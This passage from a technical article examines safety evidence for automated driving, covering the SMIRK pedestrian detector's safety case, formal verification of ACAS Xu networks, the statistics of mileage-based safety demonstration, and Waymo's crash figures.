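Only 67 test images showed crowded scenes. The measured miss rate on them was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but the small sample raises the cautious estimate to 11% and the chance of a dangerous series to about one in 500. Weighting each kind of scene by how common it is gives a combined chance of one in 10,000, almost 90% of which comes from crowded scenes. More test images might reduce this figure considerably without any change to the detector.

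Even one in 10,000 is far too high. Salay and colleagues assume a junction every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each one. At 40 km/h, a vehicle makes 80 approaches an hour, so it could crash as often as once every 125 hours. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it also counts every series of 14 misses as a crash.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. The invented cases below show how much this matters.

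| How the misses occur | Images missed | Approaches with 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in any approach | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| As above, but the detector never sees one car in 1,000 | 6.8% | 1 in 990 |
| The detector never sees 6.7% of cars and always sees the rest | 6.7% | 1 in 15 |

The risk per approach varies by a factor of several thousand, even though the per-image score hardly changes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports similar results from simulations. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did, and a car with a poor detector could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short.

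### Data and training

The claim in the third stage is that the data are good enough to train and test the network. The team generated all the images in the simulator. Eight human figures each went through 616 scripted scenarios, crossing the road or moving along it at various speeds and at distances of 10 to 100 metres. Five geometric shapes crossed the road in another 100 scenarios to test for ghost braking. The simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

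The team trained the detector on two men, one woman and a cylinder. They used two more adults, a sphere and a cone for their own tests, and kept a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification. The split is demanding because a network that has only memorised the training figures will do badly on new ones.

To show that the data set is balanced, Borg and colleagues compare it with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of the whole data set and 12% of pedestrian deaths, but the part used for training contains no children.

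The data are weakest on objects other than pedestrians. A simulated scene contains only what a script puts there, so the data included no road signs, dogs or rubbish bins. Borg and colleagues recognise this as a serious limitation of simulated data. SMIRK's false-alarm rate therefore measures how well it distinguishes people from five simple shapes, and is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real roadside.

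The fourth stage covers training. YOLOv5s has about 7.5 million weights and gives each detection a confidence score. The developers set the minimum score at 0.448, which produced one false detection per 1,000 images on a held-back part of the development data. On their internal test set, the rate was four times as high because the detector mistook cones and spheres for people. The threshold had worked for the cylinder, which was in the training data, but not for these new shapes.

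The second network, an out-of-distribution monitor, is meant to catch such cases. It is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. Because the team trained it on the same images as the detector, it should reconstruct familiar things well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection.

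The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. That helped with large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone took up too little of the image to affect the error much. They then gave it only the part inside the detector's box, and switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable. With the monitor, false detections in the internal test fell to about one per 8,000 images, well within the limit.

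### Verification

In the fifth stage, engineers from a partner company who had not helped develop the network tested it on the 208,884 images reserved for verification. They concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
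| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates how well the detector performs, because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including about 5,900 that contain no pedestrian. The detector alone found 99.9% of the pedestrians in the images.

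In the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the testers applied a limit of 3%. SMIRK reached 2.3% with the monitor switched on, so it passed the test without meeting the requirement.

The same row shows that the misses were not independent. The detector alone missed pedestrians in about 0.14% of images. Two or more misses occurred in 201 of the 152,395 sequences, nearly 70 times the roughly three expected if misses at that rate were scattered at random.

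The monitor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, but it also made SMIRK reject 2,762 pedestrians whom the detector had found. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, probably because he is dressed unlike the three figures in the training data. Borg and colleagues do not say how many images of him were within 50 metres, but there should be about 29,000, since all the figures went through the same scenarios. If so, SMIRK missed him roughly 9% of the time at that range, which exceeds the 7% limit and seems to conflict with the requirement that appearance should not matter. They looked more closely at the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, and found that SMIRK met the limits for the child.

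Borg and colleagues missed or passed over these problems, but other people can find them because the results are public.

### Deployment

In the final stage, the team claims that the network still meets its requirements inside the complete system. The team identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, and chose 25 that together covered every pair of values. In all 25, SMIRK braked at the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, and in one the car was still travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) on impact. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape. It also succeeded when the team repeated the scenarios with small random changes.

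These tests show that the parts work together, but 50 runs with pedestrians are too few to find rare failures. A fault that affected one encounter in 100 would more likely than not have gone undetected. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him every time, so the system tests did not reveal the weakness seen in the image results.

The deployment argument also relies on the driver. When the monitor rejects an image, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver. It then keeps rejecting that object for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. A single monitor error can therefore become the kind of persistent miss that makes the calculation that assumes independence misleading. A driverless car would have no driver to correct the error, so it would have to slow down for unfamiliar objects in the road.

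### A network that can be checked by proof

Engineers can get evidence about a neural network from proofs as well as tests. They have proved some properties of a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes how 45 small networks replace a large lookup table to save memory and time. Each network takes five numbers (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the two speeds) and outputs advice to continue on course or turn. According to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), such a network has around 13,000 weights, compared with SMIRK's 7.5 million.

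With so few inputs, engineers can write down what the network should do. For example, they might require that it never advise staying on course when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This requirement applies to a range of distances, angles and speeds that contains infinitely many situations, so testing can't check them all.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for checking whether a neural network meets a requirement for every input in a given range. The networks consist of weighted sums followed by a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The program translates the network into equations and inequalities, then searches for an input that breaks the requirement. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the program at first allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent and repairs them as it searches. It splits a ReLU into positive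 and negative cases only where it has to, which keeps the number of combinations manageable. If no input breaks the requirement, the requirement holds across the whole range. If one does, engineers have a concrete counterexample.

*Reluplex* proved several such properties of the 45 prototype networks. It also proved that, for certain inputs, small disturbances would not change the advice. Later work has used a list of ten desired properties, and *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* identified networks that violate some of them. Even for networks of this size, *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that proofs take many hours and may still be unfinished after 12 hours.

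SMIRK's safety case relies on testing because, Borg and colleagues write, formal methods are less mature for networks as complex as YOLOv5. That may improve, since *Conv-Reluplex* extends formal verification to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. The lack of a specification is harder to overcome, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of the camera's 360,960 pixels. Engineers can prove that slightly changing the pixels of one photograph will not make the network miss the person in it, but the proof applies only to that photograph. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people mean by a task and what they can state as requirements a "semantic gap".

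The ACAS Xu proofs avoid this gap by starting from perception's output. If a sensor misjudges the distance to another aircraft, the network may give advice that is correct only for the misjudged distance.

### Work since SMIRK

Some researchers now try to connect the two approaches by proving that a vehicle stays safe as long as perception errors remain within known bounds. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls such a bound a perception contract. The method starts with a controller that would be safe if perception were perfect, such as one that follows another car, and adjusts the output of the real perception software so that the controller remains safe despite the errors. Rain and fog can make the errors larger, so engineers still need data to show that the bounds hold in the conditions where the vehicle will drive.

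Other work looks for weaknesses that an average hides, such as SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker. *CUBICS* (2026) is about estimating how well safety-relevant learned components perform in different situations. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) train a monitor to learn readable rules for when to trust a detector, based on conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. On their driving data, it improved safety more than existing monitors while keeping the system available. But it can use only the conditions that engineers chose to measure, so a pedestrian in unusual clothes on a clear day might not trigger it.

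Monitors are now a recognised part of safety arguments, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) examines how they can supply evidence for those arguments. SMIRK's results suggest that this evidence should always include the number of correct detections the monitor rejects.

The argument may also have to change as carmakers adopt larger models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites SMIRK and deals with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and language into driving actions. If one network does all of this, there may be no separate pedestrian detector to set a miss rate for.

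### European aviation rules

ISO/PAS 8800 has since provided guidance on developing AI components for cars. Aviation regulators are going further and writing rules for approving learned software. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority says in *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* that it is doing so because the existing certification specifications it considers do not adequately cover machine learning.

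In 2020 and 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with the company Daedalean on how to assure neural networks for safety-critical uses, including what guarantees could be made about their performance. EASA then published guidance on machine learning, now in its second issue as the *Concept Paper*. Its central idea is learning assurance, which applies the rigor of aviation software development to data and training. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. EASA describes its own process as a W because it adds a second V for learning. Engineers verify the trained model, then verify it again once it is running on the aircraft's hardware. Much of this resembles AMLAS, but a regulator can make it a condition of approval.

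In November 2025 the agency took the first step towards doing so with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, as reported in Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

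The first proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under human oversight. EASA lists drone manufacturers among those affected. Separate rules govern the approval that drone operators need for higher-risk flights. If no human oversees a drone that uses a learned detector to avoid people, the drone would fall outside both categories.

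## How many miles it takes to show that a vehicle is safe

Tests of a single component, such as SMIRK's detector, cannot show how often a whole vehicle will kill someone. The most direct way to find out is to drive the vehicle and count the deaths. But human drivers in the United States cause only about one death every 92 million miles, so a test fleet can drive for years without killing anyone and still prove very little about how often it will.

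### The rule of three

Assume that a vehicle causes deaths at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on any other. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For small *r* this is almost exactly

P(no deaths in *n* miles) = exp(−*rn*).

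To rule out a rate *r* with 95% confidence, the maker must drive far enough that a vehicle with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting exp(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the distance needed is about 3/*r*. This result is known as the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

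"95% confidence" means that a vehicle as dangerous as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time. It does not mean that a vehicle that passes has a 95% probability of being safe. Vehicles safer than human drivers would often fail too. A vehicle that is 20% safer has a 9% chance of passing, which requires finishing without a death. The chance is 22% for a vehicle that is twice as safe and about 75% for one that is ten times as safe.

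### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

Kalra and Paddock also give much larger figures for other questions. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet has caused *x* deaths, the random scatter in that count is about √*x*, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√*x* as a fraction of the count. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, the number expected over that distance at the human rate.

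Showing that a vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer vehicle about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 by chance, so the gap of 25 is two and a half times the chance variation, which gives the vehicle an 80% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 5 billion miles gives only a 50% chance of passing the same test. For a vehicle that is 5% safer, an 80% chance of passing requires 215 billion miles.

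The 275-million-mile test is much shorter because it compares zero deaths with the three expected from human drivers. A vehicle that is only slightly safer than human drivers will rarely drive that far without a death, so its maker has to distinguish between two similar death counts, which requires both counts to be large.

### After a death

If people die during the test, the maker can still pass by driving further. The distance has to be long enough that a vehicle with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of causing so few deaths. Applying Kalra and Paddock's formula for a test with failures gives these distances:

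| Deaths during the test | Miles needed | Deaths per 100 million miles in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0 |
| 1 | 435 million | 0.23 |
| 2 | 578 million | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 0.64 |

These figures hold only if the maker chooses the distance in advance. A company might plan to drive 275 million miles, extend the test to 435 million after one death, and extend it again to 578 million after a second. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then have three chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would be 9% instead of 5%. A regulator who lets the company add miles after each death is applying a weaker test than the one in the table.

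### What the calculation assumes

Using a vehicle's past record to predict its risk assumes a constant rate in an unchanged operating domain. The risk varies from mile to mile, but this matters little if the mix of miles stays the same. A hypothetical vehicle might cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on dry roads and 6.4 on wet ones. If a tenth of its miles are wet, its average is 1.09, the same as the human rate. In a city where half the miles are wet, the same vehicle with the same software would average 3.45, about three times the rate in the company's old record.

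The human death rate also depends on which roads are counted. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers motorways, country lanes and motorcycles, and it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. If human drivers cause half as many deaths per mile on the streets where a robotaxi works, its maker needs twice as many miles to show that it is as safe as they are.

**Independent events.** The cars in a fleet all run the same software, so they can have common-cause failures, for instance when a storm knocks out traffic lights across a city. Suppose a fleet's long-run death rate equals the human rate, but its deaths come in groups of ten. The groups are then a tenth as frequent as single deaths would be, so the chance of no deaths in 275 million miles is exp(−0.3), or 74%, instead of 5%. Ruling out the human rate with the same confidence would take 2.75 billion miles.

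Large fleets make this problem worse because they can cover the required distance before the seasons change. RAND's 100 cars would drive through twelve winters, while 10,000 cars could cover the same distance in under seven weeks without driving in snow, yet the rule of three gives the same result for both.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. If RAND's fleet received new software every six weeks, each version would drive about 2.5 million miles. Driving that far without a death would rule out only death rates above 120 per 100 million miles, about 110 times the human rate.

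Most updates presumably improve the software, but a bad one could make the vehicle far less safe. With conventional software, reviewers can at least trace which functions a change affects. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights, so a model that gets better at recognising scooters may get worse at something nobody thought to retest.

### The limits set out in 1993

Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem, since a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

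Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined reliability growth models as a possible shortcut. These models fit a curve to the failure rate as engineers remove bugs, then extend it to predict the rate after the latest fix. For one experimental program, the curve reached the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will survive a further time *t* is

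*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for some time without a failure therefore has only a one-half chance of running that long again without one. A car that has driven 275 million miles without a death has even odds of a death in the next 275 million. This is consistent with the rule of three, because the car's death rate can be below the human rate and still be well above zero.

Safety is easier to demonstrate for cars than for airliners. At 25 mph, human driving results in about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, some 270 times the aviation limit. Waymo's fleet would need about two years to drive 275 million miles at its 2025 and 2026 pace. But developers often aim to be much safer than human drivers. Demonstrating that a vehicle is 100 times as safe would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

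### Starting from a belief

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that reaching high confidence after a feasible amount of testing requires strong prior beliefs and good reasons for them. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine these beliefs with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance that a vehicle with that death rate would have produced the test record, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the updated probability of each death rate.

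Nobody can justify a complete prior for a new vehicle. Assessors tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when the record contains few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on that choice. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that can be defended, such as "I am 90% sure that the vehicle meets its design target", and then uses the prior that fits this belief and is least favourable to the claim that the vehicle is safe.

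In their main example the target is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and the claim is that the vehicle is no worse than human drivers. With a clean record, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly on the target. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a vehicle that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to catch. After 69 million miles without a death, the calculation looks like this:

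| | Vehicle just meets the target | Vehicle slightly worse than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of 69 million clean miles | 0.993 | 0.471 |
| Product | 0.893 | 0.047 |
| Posterior probability | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The maker can become 95% sure with a quarter of RAND's distance because of the prior it starts with. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no miles, one who starts out 50% sure needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

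The argument therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could have a simple safety system, free of machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. That is a good reason to trust the brakes, but a weaker reason to trust that the vehicle will stop for a pedestrian whom no sensor has recognised, because the safety system needs a signal to trigger it. A developer's past success is not much help either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone who starts with no knowledge of a development method, *n* successes in *n* attempts give an expected chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. Reaching 90% this way would take eight earlier vehicles already known to have met the target, which no developer has.

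A single death also raises the required mileage far more under this method. With the same 90% prior and one death, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with RAND's 435 million. After a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a vehicle that meets the target is almost perfect, with one death per million billion miles, the lowest rate they consider physically possible. A death is then nearly impossible unless the vehicle misses the target. If the assessor sets the lowest possible rate at one death per 100 billion miles instead, the requirement drops to about 710 million miles. Nobody can measure this rate, so an assessor should show how much the answer depends on it.

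Assessors also cannot reuse a cautious prior for another purpose. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that a prior's conservatism depends on the data, the statistical model and the claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that gives the highest expected death rate is over-optimistic when used to calculate confidence that the rate is below a limit.

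### What carries over to a new release

The same method lets an assessor give partial weight to an old version's miles. Zhao and colleagues take a version with 69 million clean miles and ask how many its successor needs before an assessor can be 95% confident that the successor is no worse than human drivers. The answer depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did not make the vehicle more dangerous.

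| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With a doubt of 1%, the new version needs 19 million miles of driving, which is a lot between releases. The argument for the old version started from a 90% belief that it met the target, while the argument for the new one starts only from the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. This is why the bottom row looks absurd next to the old version's total of only 69 million miles. If the engineers can defend the 90% belief for the new version directly, they should do so.

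The same calculation applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a milder change, from winter to summer in one city. In its example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. But 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, and more winter driving eventually stops helping. The paper leaves the combination of new conditions and new software to future work, though a growing robotaxi company usually changes both at once.

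### Ways to need fewer miles

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed methods for reducing road testing, each of which reduces the miles needed by adding an assumption. They found that all the methods had gaps or other serious shortcomings and that none could replace road testing entirely.

The simplest way to reduce the miles needed is to count something more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure falls to 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to an engineers' mailing list replying to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the more important measure, because seat belts and airbags will still stop most of them from becoming fatal.

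This assumes that an automated vehicle's crashes are as likely to kill as a human driver's. At RAND's rates, human drivers cause one death per 174 reported crashes. A vehicle with half as many crashes, each three times as likely to be fatal, would cause about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers cause. That could happen if the software prevented many minor collisions but the vehicle sometimes hit a pedestrian without braking. Its airbags would not protect the pedestrian. Injury counts are a better compromise, particularly if the maker separately reports serious injuries and injuries to people outside the vehicle.

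Near misses are even more common. During supervised testing, companies record disengagements, when control passes from the software to the safety driver. The disengagement rate has tended to fall over the years, but Zhao and colleagues warn against treating that trend as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, and sometimes miss a danger that passes harmlessly. As the software improves, they may also pay less attention and intervene less often, which also lowers the rate. Extrapolating the trend assumes that every update is an improvement. If the latest update made the vehicle worse, the trend will not reflect that until failures begin.

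Coarse records can mislead even a careful assessor. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log may record that the monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such data conservatively can still make dangerously optimistic claims. They add that successive decisions, like a detector's successive images, may not be independent.

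Another approach is to test scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, calculate risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and the severity of the result, then adding up all the scenarios. Here is an invented example with only two:

| Scenario | Occurrences per 100 million miles | Chance of a crash | Chance that a crash is fatal | Deaths |
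|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.5 |

The total of 0.6 is well below the human rate. But if pedestrians step out twice as often as the maker estimated, the total is 1.1 and the vehicle is no longer safer than human drivers. A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is, so the method depends on accurate frequencies and a nearly complete list.

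Many companies test difficult scenarios without weighting them by how often they occur. This is a good way to find bugs, but it doesn't estimate the remaining risk. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of IBM software in which many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. Ordinary driving is good at finding these more frequent faults. The paper's models show that neither scenario testing nor road testing is always better.

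Accelerated simulation makes dangerous events happen more often than they do on the road, then corrects the crash count for their real frequency. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique called importance sampling to do this. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 real trips, and engineers make it happen once in 100 simulated trips. In a million simulated trips, the vehicle meets 10,000 cut-ins and crashes in 50 of them. Because the cut-ins were 1,000 times too common, each crash counts as a thousandth of one, and the estimate is 0.05 crashes per million trips. Without the acceleration, the engineers would have needed about a billion trips to see 50 crashes.

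The weighting is mathematically sound, but it assumes that simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the true crash rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate. Weighting also cannot recover a crash that the simulator is unable to produce. For example, a simulator that gives the planning software a perfect list of nearby objects will never show a crash caused by perception missing a pedestrian. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which revisits their earlier paper, makes the general point that when fast computers make enormous numbers of tests possible, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result can be trusted.

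### Carrying passengers before the proof is complete

Companies cannot finish proving that a vehicle is safe before they deploy it, so Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence arrives. Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version called confidence bootstrapping, in which the operator limits each stage of deployment to what the record so far supports and expands deployment as the vehicles drive more miles without failures.

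By a rough estimate using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a death, with no other evidence that it is safe, has a 91% chance of driving another million without one. Its chance of reaching 275 million without a death is under 4%, even if the miles are divided into small stages. Like Waymo's mileage caps, the stages only limit the harm done before the company can stop.

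## What Waymo's driverless miles show

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes detailed figures for how far its cars have driven without a human driver, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle, through the end of June 2026, the latest period it has published. Per million miles, its cars were involved in 0.01 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The human benchmark, the rate for human drivers on comparable roads, is 0.21. Waymo presents this as 95% fewer serious crashes.

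### Three crashes instead of 58

Waymo's summary gives the difference between the two counts (55 crashes) and the exact percentage (94.82%), which is enough to recover the counts. If human drivers would have had *E* serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had *W*, then

*E* − *W* ≈ 55 and *W*/*E* ≈ 0.0518,

so *E* is about 58 and *W* is 3. The rates for individual cities imply two crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

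Three serious crashes is a small count, which chance could have made smaller or larger. The 95% confidence interval for the fleet's average over this distance runs from 0.62 to 8.8. A fleet that averaged 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 0.62 would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Compared with the benchmark of 58, the interval gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. It would include the human rate only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

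The count was also three in Waymo's release of data through December 2025, when the expected number was 38. The fleet added no serious crashes to the count over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20. Some crashes may still be missing from the count, because Waymo counts a serious injury only if a police report confirms it, and lists the case as "unknown" until it obtains one. Three late additions would double the count and lower the reduction to 90%.

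Less severe crashes give much larger samples. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with any reported injury, where human drivers would have had 1,024. They also imply about 80 crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, where human drivers would have had 437. Both are reductions of 82%.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Serious crashes: Waymo / expected | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes |
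|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 / 9.5 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 / 33 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 / 10 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 / 3.6 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 / 1.9 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's own injury rate varies little from city to city, while the benchmark varies by a factor of more than three. The difference between 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles therefore comes mostly from the benchmark. The absence of serious crashes in Atlanta is weak evidence so far, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same result.

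### Rear-end crashes

The reduction also depends on the type of crash. These are the main types in which someone reported an injury:

| Crash type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
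| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The likely reason is that a car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but can do little about the driver behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), separated the two cases. In two-vehicle crashes, driverless Waymos rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos at a rate 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, but there were only 13 such crashes, and the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

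*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same imbalance across all companies that file federal crash reports. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Human drivers, as a group, hit and are hit equally often.

A car that brakes abruptly for no good reason could also cause this pattern. Jang found that the automated cars were standing still in 52% of rear-end impacts, compared with 65% for human-driven cars hit from behind. This is evidence against a habit of stopping unexpectedly, but weaker evidence against harsh braking, because a car can be hit while it is still slowing down. The IIHS result is more reassuring, because other drivers don't seem to hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other's, even if Waymo's braking does provoke some collisions.

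### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under the agency's 2021 Standing General Order. A company must report qualifying crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Crash counts for human drivers come from state records of police-reported crashes, and their mileage comes from state estimates for the same counties. Waymo adjusts the human figures, and several of its choices could bias the result.

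| Choice | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|
| Take human crashes from police reports | Against Waymo, because drivers leave many crashes unreported |
| Raise the human injury count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports | Either way, because 32% is a national estimate |
| Make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags | Against Waymo, if some of these crashes also go unreported |
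| Leave out freeways | Probably little on city streets, but the result does not cover freeway driving |
| Weight the human rate towards the areas where Waymo drives | For Waymo if its cars use the safer streets within an area, against it if they drive more at night |
| Count a serious injury only when a police report confirms it | For Waymo, while reports are missing |
| Count a crash only if something touches the Waymo | For Waymo, if its cars cause others to collide unusually often |

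The correction for unreported injuries divides the human count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without it, the benchmark for all cities would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction does not affect the 95% figure for serious crashes.

Weighting by area can change the human benchmark more than correcting for unreported crashes. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so Waymo adjusts the city-wide human rate to match where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area and didn't correct for unreported crashes. Dividing their human injury rates by 0.68 to add that correction gives 1.96 per million miles for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost identical to Waymo's 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco it gives 1.87, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 6.71.

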